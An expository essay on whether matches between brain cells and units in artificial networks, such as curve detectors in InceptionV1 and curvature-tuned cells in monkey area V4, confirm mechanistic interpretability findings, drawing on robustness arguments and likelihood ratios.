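# Convergence between brains and artificial networks as evidence that interpretability findings are real

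## Features, circuits and the claim that brains can confirm them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network works by describing its parts and what each one computes. In a typical finding, a researcher reports that one unit in a network that classifies photographs detects curves. A sceptic replies that the method would produce tidy-looking results whether or not the network does anything with curves, because there are thousands of units to choose from and the technique can turn any of them into a picture. Some researchers have looked to neuroscience for an answer. Animal brains also contain cells that respond to curves, and neuroscientists found those with electrodes, without any interpretability software. Those who make this comparison reason that if the brain and the network share the structure, the description of the network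 is unlikely to be an accident of the method.

People cite matches between brains and artificial networks in support of different claims about features and circuits, and the strength of the evidence depends on which claim is being made.

### Units, features and circuits

An artificial neural network is a stack of layers of units. A unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. (Some networks use a smoother rule.) With weights of 2 and −1 and no constant, inputs of 3 and 1 give an output of 5, while inputs of 1 and 4 give −2, so the output is 0. Researchers call the output the unit's activation, and say the unit fires when its activation is above zero. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the network's final answers are good, so nobody decides what a unit in the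 middle should respond to.

Unit 379 in layer 3b of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014, could serve as an example of the units in dispute. Much of *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) is about this unit. It fires in about 11% of cases across ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and most strongly for arcs in one orientation. InceptionV1 developed curve detectors while learning to name what is in a photograph, down to the breed of a dog, although nothing in its training specified them.

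A feature is a property of the input that a unit responds to; for unit 379 it is a curve in a particular orientation. A feature can also belong to a direction in the network's activity, which is a weighted sum of several units' activations, such as 0.6 times one unit's activation plus 0.8 times another's. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, the essay that established much of this vocabulary, define a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning any single number that depends on the picture. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also require that the activation predict the presence of some concept and be causally relevant to it, so that raising or suppressing the activation changes what the network does. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that a satisfying formal definition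 is still missing. Two people who disagree about whether a feature exists may therefore be applying different tests.

A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections through which the network computes some of them from others. Unit 379 gets its input partly from rougher curve detectors one layer down. A five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position, connects each of these to a later detector. Olah and colleagues found that when the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights lie along an arc. The later unit adds up evidence for many short curves, each tangent to one longer curve. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights, so they lower the total. The same arrangement, rotated to match each unit's orientation, recurs in the other curve units of the layer. This makes it a motif, which is a pattern of tuning, connection or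 dynamics that appears in more than one place or system.

Several tools for studying a unit come directly from visual neuroscience. One is the receptive field, the part of the input that can change a unit's response. If a unit takes input from a three-by-three patch of units, and each of those takes input from a three-by-three patch of neighbouring pixels, the first unit's receptive field is five pixels square.

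A tuning curve plots a unit's response as the experimenter varies one property of the stimulus. Cammarata and colleagues rotated images that excited unit 379 and found that its activation peaked around a preferred orientation. As the image turned and unit 379 stopped responding, a neighbouring curve unit began to fire. The units left some gaps in the orientations they covered, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports further curve features tuned to orientations between those of the known neurons.

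Feature visualization produces a picture of what a unit responds to. A program starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to make the chosen unit fire more strongly. For unit 379, the result is an arc with contrasting colours on its two sides and faint lines perpendicular to the edge.

In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has units, so individual units respond to unrelated things. For example, one layer of InceptionV1 has a unit that responds to cars and little else, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs.

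To pull such mixtures apart, researchers now often use a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. If h is the list of activations in the layer, z the list of feature strengths and D the step that turns z back into activations, the standard version learns by making this quantity small, on average over many inputs:

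‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term measures how badly the rewritten activity matches the original. The right-hand term adds up the feature strengths, and the number λ sets how heavily that sum counts, so minimising the total leaves most features at zero. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on the word "bank" in both senses; a larger dictionary may split it into one feature for investment banks and another for river banks. The training imposes this sparsity, so it is not an observation about the network.

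Neuroscientists describe biological neurons in much the same way, by what makes them fire, both in vision and well beyond it. For example, a place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, that fires when an animal is at a particular location. As a rat explores a box, one place cell might fire only near the north-east corner and another only beside the south wall.

### Three speculative claims

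*Zoom In*, published in March 2020 by researchers then at OpenAI, opened a series of articles on the inner workings of vision networks. It makes three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, and that researchers can study both rigorously. The third, now known as the universality hypothesis, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

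The essay calls all of this "deliberately speculative". It is modelled on three statements about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of them survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues saw value in stating the strong version of an idea anyway, and they offered their claims partly as advice on useful ways to think about networks.

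The essay acknowledges that support for its claims is uneven. It gives seven separate arguments for curve detectors, ranging from feature visualization to a version of the circuit whose weights the researchers set by hand. For universality it offers only what it calls anecdotal evidence. The researchers had noticed a couple of low-level features in several vision architectures, and in models trained on photographs of places instead of objects. The essay also explains why correlated activity is not enough to show that two networks share a feature. A unit for fur texture in one network and a unit for dogs' bodies in another will tend to fire on the same photographs, so their activity correlates although the features differ. A proper test would characterise particular features in several models, and then check that the same pattern of weights connects them in each.

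They also thought that research on circuits could continue in a reduced form if universality turned out to be false. Researchers would then have to choose a few important networks and study each for its own sake, instead of compiling a "periodic table of visual features" that applied to all models. Universality is still treated as somewhat less central than features and circuits. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) does not include it among the working assumptions it attributes to many researchers in the field, which are that activations encode features, that layers combine these features in circuits, and that the circuits implement algorithms people can at least partly understand.

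Near the end of the essay, Olah and colleagues ask whether biological neural networks might learn the same features as artificial ones, if artificial networks do converge on the same features. They were encouraged that neuroscientists already believed brains contain curve detectors. They were more excited that an artificial network might reveal an unknown feature that biologists would then find in brains. They write that a successful prediction like this would be "extremely strong evidence" for the universality hypothesis. Curve detectors could not provide that evidence because, as *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) points out, biologists had already discovered them in the animal visual cortex. Some neuroscientists suggested a better candidate, the high-low frequency detector, which responds to fine detail on one side of its receptive field and coarse detail on the other.

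*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) explicitly extends that hypothesis to biological networks and splits it into two versions. The weak version says that networks reach analogous solutions that follow common principles, but that the particular features and circuits vary. The strong version says that the same core features and circuits arise in every model that learns a similar task from similar data by similar techniques. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels at which two systems can agree: they may produce the same outputs, compute them by the same steps, hold the same information, or contain individual components that do the same specialised job. A brain and a network might compute by the same steps without having any individual components that correspond.

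### What a match could confirm

Olah and colleagues said that a confirmed prediction would support universality. They did not say it would show that a given description of a given network is correct, which is what the sceptic at the outset disputed. The two conclusions may well be connected, but linking them requires an argument that *Zoom In* does not offer. A third conclusion, that any system doing the job would need the feature, goes beyond both.

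Whether a description is true of a network depends only on that network. "Unit 379 detects curves" could be true even if no other network, living or artificial, had ever contained a curve detector. Cammarata and colleagues suspect that disputes over such claims persist partly because each claim combines several assertions, and they separate their own into four: the unit responds to curves themselves rather than to something that accompanies them; it does so for curves of many sizes, colours and textures; it has no other significant function; and together with its neighbours it covers all orientations. An experimenter can test all four on InceptionV1 alone.

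Most sceptics target this claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish, collects cases in which interpretability methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Barez and colleagues warn that a sparse autoencoder, a second network that stands in for the one being studied, may contain features the original lacks. They also argue that labelling a unit a "borzoi detector" means choosing words and a level of detail, and that several descriptions may fit the same causal facts. A "true" description could therefore be the single correct account of the computation or, more modestly, one that predicts what the network will do, including when someone interferes with it. The modest sense is enough for the dispute about curves, because an artifact of the method would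 fail that test too.

Universality, at any level, means that a motif *recurs across systems*, so claiming it requires comparing at least two. Recurrence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a description of a single system to be true. Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of a language model that differed only in their random starting point. Of the 98,304 neurons in one medium-sized copy, 1,253 passed their threshold for having close counterparts in the others, after allowing for the resemblance expected by chance. The remaining neurons also compute something, and a correct account of one of them would still be correct if it applied nowhere else. A flawed method, meanwhile, can produce the same illusion in every network to which someone applies it.

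The most ambitious of these claims is that a motif is *required by the task*, meaning that any system that performs the task well, under stated limits on such things as energy or size, must contain it. Neuroscience has a tradition of similar explanations. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) gives the classic example of edge detectors. Humans, mice and various computer models all have detectors for edges at particular orientations, and the explanation is that such detectors are optimal for breaking down natural images on a limited energy budget. (Bosch and colleagues resist the idea that all capable systems converge on one best set of representations.) Even "optimal" falls a little short of "required", since a second-best design may do nearly as well. Some tasks plainly allow different methods. Sharkey and colleagues cite modular addition, the arithmetic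 of clock faces, which people might do by carrying digits and which a small network turned out to do with a Fourier transform.

If a task requires a motif, every system that succeeds at the task will have it. But a motif that two systems share is not necessarily required, because they can share it for other reasons, such as having learned from similar images. Even if the task did require curve detection, that would show only that InceptionV1 must detect curves somewhere, not that unit 379 detects them.

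Interpretability researchers who publish a description of a circuit are claiming that it is true of the network they studied. When they cite brains, they usually mean that the same features recur in different systems, as Olah and colleagues did. Neuroscientists who ask why a cell type exists are more often asking what the task requires. A sceptic can accept that the visual cortex has many curve detectors and still doubt that unit 379 in the network is one, so recurrence alone doesn't confirm the original description, though it is easy to treat it as if it did.

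## How much a match between a brain and a network should count

Researchers who cite the brain in support of a description of a network rely on an everyday kind of reasoning. Two witnesses who have never met and who tell the same odd story are more believable together than either would be alone, because they are unlikely to have invented the same thing. For curve detectors, the argument goes as follows:

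1. The visual cortex and InceptionV1 have different origins. Evolution and experience produced the cortex, and an automatic training procedure produced the network.
2. Researchers studied the two by different methods. They recorded from animals with electrodes, and they examined the network with feature visualization and by reading its weights.
3. They arrived at the same description in both cases: some cells or units respond to curves in a particular orientation.
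4. If the description of the network were an artifact of the method, its agreement with the brain would be a coincidence, and an unlikely one.
5. So the description of the network is probably true.

Every premise here can fail. The brain and the networks do not have wholly separate origins. Cao and Yamins (2021) note in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* that the people who built the most brain-like vision networks wanted to win image-classification contests and knew little neuroscience, but used designs that went back to researchers inspired by the brain. The methods also overlap. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, present one set of analytical tools for both brains and artificial networks. Two descriptions may agree only because both are loose. "Responds to curves" fits many cells that have little else in common, but few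 cells fit "responds to arcs of one orientation, at many sizes, and stops responding when the arc is rotated". A chance match is unlikely only if researchers made few comparisons before they found one. Neuroscientists may also have described the brain wrongly.

The argument also rests on the unstated premise that a real feature is more likely than an artifact to have a counterpart in the brain. If brains and networks solved their problems in unrelated ways, a correct description of InceptionV1 would match the brain no more often than a mistaken one. The premise is a form of the universality hypothesis, and it connects universality to the truth of a particular description, a link that *Zoom In* left out.

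### The argument in numbers

A likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the observation is a match with the brain, and the rival to a true description is an artifact of the method. The ratio converts the odds before the match into the odds after it:

odds after = odds before × P(match, if true) / P(match, if artifact)

The numbers below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and they serve only to show how the argument behaves when a premise weakens.

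Suppose a researcher gives the description a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that the chance of finding a matching cell type in the brain is 0.3 if the description is true and 0.03 if it is an artifact. The first figure is well below 1 because neuroscientists have described only some of the brain's cells, and because a real feature of the network may have no counterpart in the brain. The ratio of the two chances is 0.3 / 0.03 = 10, so a single match raises the odds to 10 to 1 and the probability to 0.91.

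Now suppose that the researchers used the same method on both systems. They might have synthesized one image to excite the unit and another to excite the neuron, with a procedure that tends to draw arcs whatever it is applied to. The same flaw could produce both pictures, so the chance of a match if the finding is an artifact is higher, say 0.2. The ratio drops to 1.5 and the probability to 0.6, so the researchers would have learned very little, even though the pictures would look just as alike as before.

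A wide search weakens the evidence even more. Suppose the researcher looks through 20 biological cell types for any resemblance, and each has a 0.03 chance of a spurious match. If the description is an artifact, the chance that at least one of them matches is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 0.46. If the description is true, one cell type has the 0.3 chance of being a genuine counterpart and the other 19 can still match by accident, so the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.7 × 0.97¹⁹, or about 0.61. The ratio of these chances is only about 1.3, and the probability that the description is true ends up at about 0.57. If the researcher names a single cell type before looking, the ratio is 10 again.

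By the same figures, a failed comparison is only weak evidence against the description. With one cell type named in advance, the chance of finding no match is 0.7 if the description is true and 0.97 if it is an artifact, so finding none lowers the probability that the description is true only from 0.5 to 0.42. Researchers who report only their successes will mislead their readers, but each unreported failure would have counted for much less than a success.

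The effect of a match also depends on how probable the description was beforehand. At a ratio of 10, a match raises a probability of 0.1 to 0.53, which leaves the description about as likely to be wrong as right, and raises a probability of 0.95 to 0.995. Olah and colleagues already had seven lines of evidence for their curve detectors, so the resemblance to the visual cortex could add little. A match can raise the probability most for descriptions that few people have tested, but these are often vague, and vague descriptions are the easiest to match by accident.

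### Agreement and independence

Philosophers of science discuss arguments from agreement as "robustness". Much of the debate starts from Levins's *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), which addresses a problem much like the one about unit 379. A faithful model of a community of species might need a hundred simultaneous equations that nobody could solve. Biologists therefore use simplified models with assumptions they know to be false, and they cannot easily tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." If the models all lead to a similar result, that result probably does not depend on any one simplification.

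Levins also described two models of population growth whose agreement should not count as evidence, because it came from a flaw they shared. In both models, a species that multiplies faster has a smaller population on average. A high growth rate speeds up the recovery of a small population, as intended, but it also speeds up the crash of a population that has grown too large, which is not what biologists meant by a growth rate. In the simpler model, adding a term for outside predators can reverse the result.

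In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt gave the idea a much wider scope. In a passage that Weisberg (2005) quotes in *Robustness Analysis*, Wimsatt describes all uses of robustness as ways of distinguishing the real from the illusory, and the thing under study from "artifacts of perspective". People who cite matches between brains and networks want to distinguish real features from artifacts in the same way.

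Orzack and Sober (1993) made the best-known attack on Levins in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*. They noted that a scientist may know that at least one of the models is true, know that all of them are false, or know neither. Agreement guarantees a true result only if at least one model is true. But scientists turn to robustness because all their models are idealized, and so strictly false. Models that share a mistake will agree as readily as sound ones, so agreement proves little unless there is some reason to think that their errors are independent. Orzack and Sober also objected that Levins seemed to be offering confirmation without data, since he compared models only with one another.

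The objection about data is weaker against a match between a brain and a network, because both are real systems that have been measured. The objection about independence applies in full, and it is why the ratio in the example fell from 10 to 1.5 when both systems were studied with the same method.

Levins replied in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993) that Orzack and Sober had analysed the wrong argument. Models, he wrote, are seldom simply true or false. Each has a core C, which all the models share and which the scientist believes or wants to test, and a variable part V, which is there for convenience. If C implies a result R when combined with V₁, with V₂ and with every other admissible alternative, then R follows from C alone. If the alternatives are incomplete but cover a wide range, the scientist may still conclude that C usually implies R. Scientists use observation to choose the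 core and the plausible alternatives, and again to test the predictions.

For interpretability, this reasoning suggests varying the method on the same network rather than comparing the network with a brain, because the worry is that a description depends on the method. If feature visualization, tuning curves and the weights all indicate that unit 379 is a curve detector, that description probably doesn't depend on the quirks of any one method. A comparison with the cortex changes both the method and the system, so a failure to match is hard to interpret. The method may have misled the researchers, or the cortex may work differently.

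Weisberg defends robustness with an example from fisheries and farming, the effect of a poison that kills both predators and prey. In the simplest model, prey grow at a rate r, predators die at a rate m, and b measures how efficiently predators turn captured prey into offspring. The average number of predators per prey animal works out as

ρ = rb / m

The poison lowers r and raises m, so ρ falls and prey become more common relative to predators. With r = 1, b = 0.2 and m = 0.4, there is one predator for every two prey. If the poison changes r to 0.8 and m to 0.6, there is about one for every four. The result still holds if biologists add a limit on how many prey the habitat supports or how much each predator eats, although other properties of the simple model disappear.

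According to Weisberg, robustness analysis identifies a conditional statement: other things being equal, if a certain causal structure is present, a certain property will follow. The analysis doesn't itself confirm anything, and it still takes observation to find out whether a particular sea or field has that structure. Likewise, a finding that networks trained on photographs generally develop curve detectors would make the description of unit 379 more plausible but wouldn't confirm it.

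### How many ways there are to do the job

Independence affects how likely a match is if the finding is an artifact, while the chance of a match if the description is true depends on how often separate systems arrive at the same solution. Biologists study this question in convergent evolution, where distantly related lineages independently acquire similar structures, as several groups of animals acquired fins. They take this as a sign that fins suit swimming. They don't draw the same conclusion when two species inherited a structure from a common ancestor, because it may have evolved only once. Curve-selective cells in cats and monkeys may likewise come from one early mammal, in which case they are a single piece of evidence about convergence. An artificial network has no such ancestor, which makes it an attractive comparison.

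Cao and Yamins give a general reason to expect convergence. Harder tasks have fewer solutions, which they call the contravariance principle. They count one task as harder than another if everything that solves the first also solves the second, so the principle is, as they say, true almost by definition. Far fewer networks can sort real photographs into a thousand categories than can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, so any two that can sort the photographs are more likely to resemble each other, and to resemble a primate's visual system.

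Cao and Yamins's main evidence is that networks trained only to classify images, without any neural recordings, predict the responses of neurons in a monkey's visual areas. Untrained networks did worse, and so did layers of the trained network that corresponded to the wrong brain area. Cao and Yamins argue that this success would be close to a miracle if the networks shared nothing important with the brain. They also describe two ways this reasoning can fail. An easy task may have had many possible solutions, and evolution happened to produce one of them. Or an animal's development may have allowed only one solution, even though an engineer could have found others. In either case, we shouldn't expect a network that performs the task to look like the brain.

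Comparisons of this kind usually involve a linear map, which lets a neuron correspond to a weighted mixture of many units. A good fit does not show that any single unit has a counterpart. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that under certain conditions single units must correspond as well. A unit that outputs zero below a threshold puts a kink in what the next layer computes, at the point where the unit switches on. A linear map can stretch and mix activity but cannot remove a kink. If two networks match up to a linear map both before and after such a step, their kinks must be in the same places, and the units that caused them must pair off. In the exact version of the theorem, the fraction of a layer's units that pair off is at least

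m / d

where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number that a network of that design has to use there to reach a given level of performance. If a task needs at least 600 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 60% of them have a partner. Harder tasks raise m. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that agreement at the last layer spreads backwards through the earlier ones.

The backward spread depends on two further assumptions. The networks must be minimal, which roughly means that no layer contains redundant units, and training must not lead them to rare settings for which the proof fails. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether trained networks and real brains meet these conditions. A brain and InceptionV1 also do not perform quite the same task. Even where the theorem holds, it pairs one unit with another without showing what either computes, so people who have misdescribed a neuron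 could easily misdescribe the matching unit in the same way.

Multiple realizability is the philosophical thesis that many distinct physical kinds can realize a single mental kind. Pain is the usual example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* uses it. Creatures with very different bodies might all feel pain, so it can't be identical to one type of physical state. If the same holds for ways of seeing, a correct description of a network gives little reason to expect a counterpart in the brain.

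How much a match counts depends largely on the level at which the systems differ. *Functional kinds in the special sciences* (2020) defends multiple realizability with examples from early vision, and argues that different physical mechanisms in different species converge on common functional properties. Systems that do the same job with different features or dynamics threaten the case for curve detectors, but differences in hardware alone do not. Some philosophers also doubt that multiple realization is as widespread as others have assumed; the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* lists Cao among them.

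Recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves and so can hold information over time, provide examples of the more threatening kind. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions even though their outputs during training were the same. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes several internal structures that arose in networks trained on the same task with the same measure of error, and compares them to biological circuits that perform the same function with different parts.

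*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) presents a method for finding different solutions to the same task. The method trains a network, then trains another with a penalty whenever the earlier network's activity predicts its own, and repeats. The usual solutions to the tasks tested store information in steady or slowly changing patterns of activity. The alternatives stored it in patterns that kept changing, and some of them performed better under difficult conditions absent from training.

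These results seriously undermine claims that a task *requires* a motif, because one working alternative is enough to refute such a claim. They are weaker evidence against the expectation that motifs will recur. The researchers had to penalize the usual solution to get a different one, which suggests that ordinary training tends to find the usual one. The tasks were also simple ones of the sort used in neuroscience laboratories, and the contravariance principle predicts many solutions for simple tasks. Yamins and Nayebi cite 2025 work by Huang and colleagues in which harder tasks made the dynamics of separately trained recurrent networks more similar, even as their weights grew more different. If that holds generally, features may recur more reliably than the exact circuits that compute them.

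The effect on the likelihood ratio depends on the case. If the task has so many solutions that a true description has only a 0.06 chance of a match, the ratio in the example falls from 10 to 2, and a match raises the probability that the description is true only to 0.67, even if the methods are fully independent.

### When both systems learned from the same data

Two systems may also share a motif because they learned from similar data. An animal's surroundings and a collection of photographs have many of the same statistical regularities, and a system that learns to represent either may pick up those regularities regardless of what it uses them for.

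A match is weak evidence that the task requires the motif if similar images would produce it in both systems anyway. Suppose the motif has a 0.9 chance of appearing in both systems if the task requires it, and a 0.1 chance if it does not. A match is then nine times as likely if the task requires the motif. But if similar images can produce the motif, the second chance might be 0.8 instead of 0.1. A match would then raise the probability of the claim only from 0.5 to 0.53. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to vary the task while keeping the data the same, or vary the data while keeping the task the same. Yamins and Nayebi draw a related distinction, expecting the closest agreement between solutions to the same task and weaker agreement between networks that learned different tasks, such as vision and language, about the same world.

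A description of what a unit in the network detects is still correct, however, if the training data explain why the unit detects it. If InceptionV1 has a unit that detects curves because its training photographs were full of curves, the unit still detects curves, since the explanation assumes that it does.

The exception is a method that would find the motif in the data alone. Suppose a researcher describes each unit by collecting the image patches that excite it most and looking for a common pattern. If nearly all the patches in the dataset contain edges, this may yield an "edge detector" even for a unit with random weights. Or suppose a sparse autoencoder receives activity that still carries most of the original image. The autoencoder may break the image into edges itself, even if no later layer uses them. The result would resemble the visual cortex because the cortex had adapted to the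 same images, and the network's computation would have played no part in the resemblance. In the numerical example, the chance of a match under an artifact might rise from 0.03 to 0.25, which leaves a ratio of 1.2.

### Present, used, and what for

A description such as "unit 379 detects curves" can mean several things, and a match with a brain does not support them equally. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the information present in a component, the information that later computations use, and the role the component plays. The orientation of a curve might be recoverable from unit 379's activation. Later layers might use that orientation, for instance to tell a wheel from a box. The unit's role might be to add up evidence from shorter curves, or to do something else that has a similar effect on the final answer.

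Presence is the weakest of these, because a system can contain information that it doesn't use. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, imagine someone throwing block letters into a pond. With a good enough instrument, an observer could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with the word. Brains can also contain information without using it. In one study that Hu and colleagues review, researchers could read an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorized the object.

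Even when a component affects behaviour, its role may be unclear. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Hu and colleagues conclude that sudden silencing upsets regions further along, so the immediate effect is a poor guide to what the silenced region itself does. A similar difficulty arises in language models, where later components can partly make up for one that researchers have removed.

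If a neuron in a brain and a unit in InceptionV1 respond to the same curves, that is some evidence that the unit carries information about curves, but little evidence about whether the network uses it. Even if experiments showed that an animal relies on its curve cells, the network could carry the same information as a by-product of something else. For a match to be evidence about a unit's role, the connections would have to agree as well, which is why Olah and colleagues wanted to see the same pattern of weights between corresponding features. Such detailed wiring is much harder to measure in a brain than the responses of single cells.

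Intervening in the network tests all this more directly. Millière and Buckner adopt an account of causation on which one thing directly causes another if some change to the first would alter the second while everything else stays fixed. Experimenters can rarely hold everything else in a brain fixed, but in an artificial network they can. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can change any part of a network at any moment, as precisely as they like, and repeat the experiment exactly. For example, they could raise unit 379's activation on a photograph that contains no curve. If the description of the circuit is right, they should be able to predict which later units will respond and by how much. The test doesn't depend on whether brains and networks converge, or on whether neuroscientists have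 described the cortex correctly.

Interventions can mislead too. Researchers often replace some of a network's activations with those from another input, but Hu and colleagues note that the outcome can vary with how they construct that input and how they score the result. A change in the final answer may also fit several accounts of what a component does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish an explanation that merely reproduces a network's outputs from one whose intermediate steps also match the network's own. To test an explanation of the second kind, an experimenter has to predict how the intervention will change the intermediate steps, as well as that the classifier will stop recognizing wheels.

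Intervening on InceptionV1 cannot show that other systems contain curve detectors. For Hu and colleagues, a mechanism found in a model is a source of hypotheses about the world outside the model, and researchers must then test those hypotheses on independent evidence.

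## Resemblances noticed after the network was studied

In most of the matches that interpretability researchers cite, neuroscientists had described the brain cells long before anyone examined the network, and someone noticed the likeness afterward. Such a likeness can still be informative, but how much depends on whether anyone measured it, who picked it out, and how many other cells and units they could have picked, since a wide enough search will turn up some likeness.

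### Curve detectors

Olah and colleagues took curve detectors as a test case because they lie between features that nearly everyone accepts and features that many people doubt. Few dispute that the first layer of a vision network learns Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at one orientation. Units for ears or cars are much more contentious. The essay gives seven arguments that the curve units are what they seem:

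1. *Feature visualization.* The optimized images reliably show curves, and everything in them is there because it made the unit fire more.
2. *Dataset examples.* The ImageNet photographs that excite a unit strongly contain curves in the expected orientation. Those that excite it moderately tend to contain flatter or tilted ones.
3. *Synthetic examples.* Artificial curves excite the unit only near its preferred orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners do not excite it strongly.
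4. *Joint tuning.* The rotation test described earlier indicates that the units detect turned versions of the same curve.
5. *Implementation.* The weights leading into the unit amount to a procedure for detecting curves.
6. *Use.* The later units that take input from it respond to things made of curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. *Handwritten circuit.* A version whose weights the researchers set by hand behaves much like the original.

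InceptionV1 assembles these units over several layers. The edge detectors are followed by units for small nested curves and for edges with short lines sticking out of them like the teeth of a comb. The next layer, 3a, has rough curve detectors, which also respond weakly to an arc turned by 180 degrees. The ten detectors in layer 3b combine the rough detectors with line detectors, through the arc-shaped weights described earlier, and no longer respond to the reversed arc. If a rough detector's orientation is slightly off, its weights are often stronger on the side of the arc that it matches better. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built artificial units on this plan, which approximated the network's own across a range of radii and orientations. A network built from a badly mistaken reading of the weights should have failed.

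Experiments on the network also gave some reason to doubt that unit 379 only detects curves. For *Curve Detectors*, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the unit had responded to each. The strongest responses were to curves. But strong responses are very rare, and once the researchers allowed for that, most curves seemed to fall among images that excited the unit weakly or not at all. They attributed this at least partly to labelling errors. When they weighted each response by its size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's average output. Barely perceptible changes to an artificial curve could also shift the unit's activation by several standard deviations.

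Detailed recordings of curvature tuning in the brain come from area V4, midway along the pathway that primates use to recognise shapes. Pasupathy and Connor (2001), in *Shape Representation in Area V4*, showed two rhesus monkeys 366 closed shapes made of points, bulges and hollows. They described each piece of a shape's outline by its angular position a around the shape's centre and by its curvature c, which runs from −1 for a sharp notch through 0 for a straight edge to 1 for a sharp point. Their model predicts a cell's response from whichever piece suits the cell best:

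response = k × maxₚ exp[ −(aₚ − μₐ)² / 2σₐ² − (cₚ − μ꜀)² / 2σ꜀² ]

Here μₐ and μ꜀ are the preferred position and curvature, σₐ and σ꜀ set how far a piece can depart from them before the response falls, and k sets the scale. One cell preferred a sharp point at the lower left, with μₐ = 229.6°, σₐ = 26.7°, μ꜀ = 1.0 and σ꜀ = 0.42. By the formula, a teardrop with its point at 225° should drive this cell to about 99% of its maximum. Turning the teardrop so that its round end, with a curvature of 0.2, is at 225° lowers the prediction to 16%.

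For that cell, predicted and actual responses correlated at 0.70. The median across cells was 0.46, or 0.57 when the model also included the neighbouring pieces of outline. The cells were also not typical of V4, because Pasupathy and Connor reported on 109 of the 409 neurons they isolated and often passed over those that seemed sensitive only to the orientation of a bar.

The V4 cells and unit 379 are tuned to slightly different things. Follow-up tests suggested that the cells' responses depend on where a point or bulge lies relative to the centre of the object. Unit 379 responds to an arc in one orientation, whether or not the arc is part of an object's outline. The two kinds of tuning are hard to distinguish with closed shapes, because a bulge at the lower left of a shape usually also faces the lower left.

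In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) presented the V4 shapes to AlexNet, an older image classifier in which Olah and colleagues also report curve detectors. They examined all 22,096 of its distinct units and fitted the V4 model to each one, except those that responded to far fewer or far more shapes than V4 cells do. In the most V4-like unit, predicted and actual responses correlated at 0.77. Its pattern of responses also stayed similar when the shapes moved, scoring 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The best values for V4 cells were 0.80 and 0.97 respectively, from separate sets of recordings. In an untrained copy of AlexNet, only about 14% of units had correlations above 0.5, and none reached the highest correlations found in the trained network. Shuffling each unit's responses among the shapes eliminated nearly all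 the good fits, so the model's flexibility alone does not explain them.

This match is quantitative, on a measure that dates from 17 years earlier, and Pospisil and colleagues reported the whole distribution as well as the best units. They also found that a good score can be misleading. One unit in an early layer fitted the V4 model about as well as the most V4-like unit in the network, and it appeared to prefer shapes with a sharp point at the upper left. But the photographs that activated it most showed that it was responding to lines at one orientation. Units in the middle layers more plausibly detected the boundaries of objects, such as the undersides of dogs' paws, or wolves' ears and church steeples.

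A description based on white shapes against a black background may fail in the same way for monkey neurons. Pospisil and colleagues suggest that V4 cells that appear to encode curvature may also be selective for texture or colour. According to *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, the images that most excite macaque V4 neurons include textured surfaces and distinct colour combinations, as well as curved contours.

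A more peculiar resemblance concerns the faint perpendicular lines in the feature visualization of unit 379, which Cammarata and colleagues call "combing". Another team used a similar procedure on a neuron in a macaque's V4, and one of the images that activated it most strongly was a circular shape with lines sticking out. *Curve Detectors* calls this resemblance weak evidence. Few people would have guessed the detail in advance, which should make the match more telling, but it involves a single neuron, and the two pictures came from similar methods, which might add such lines to many different images.

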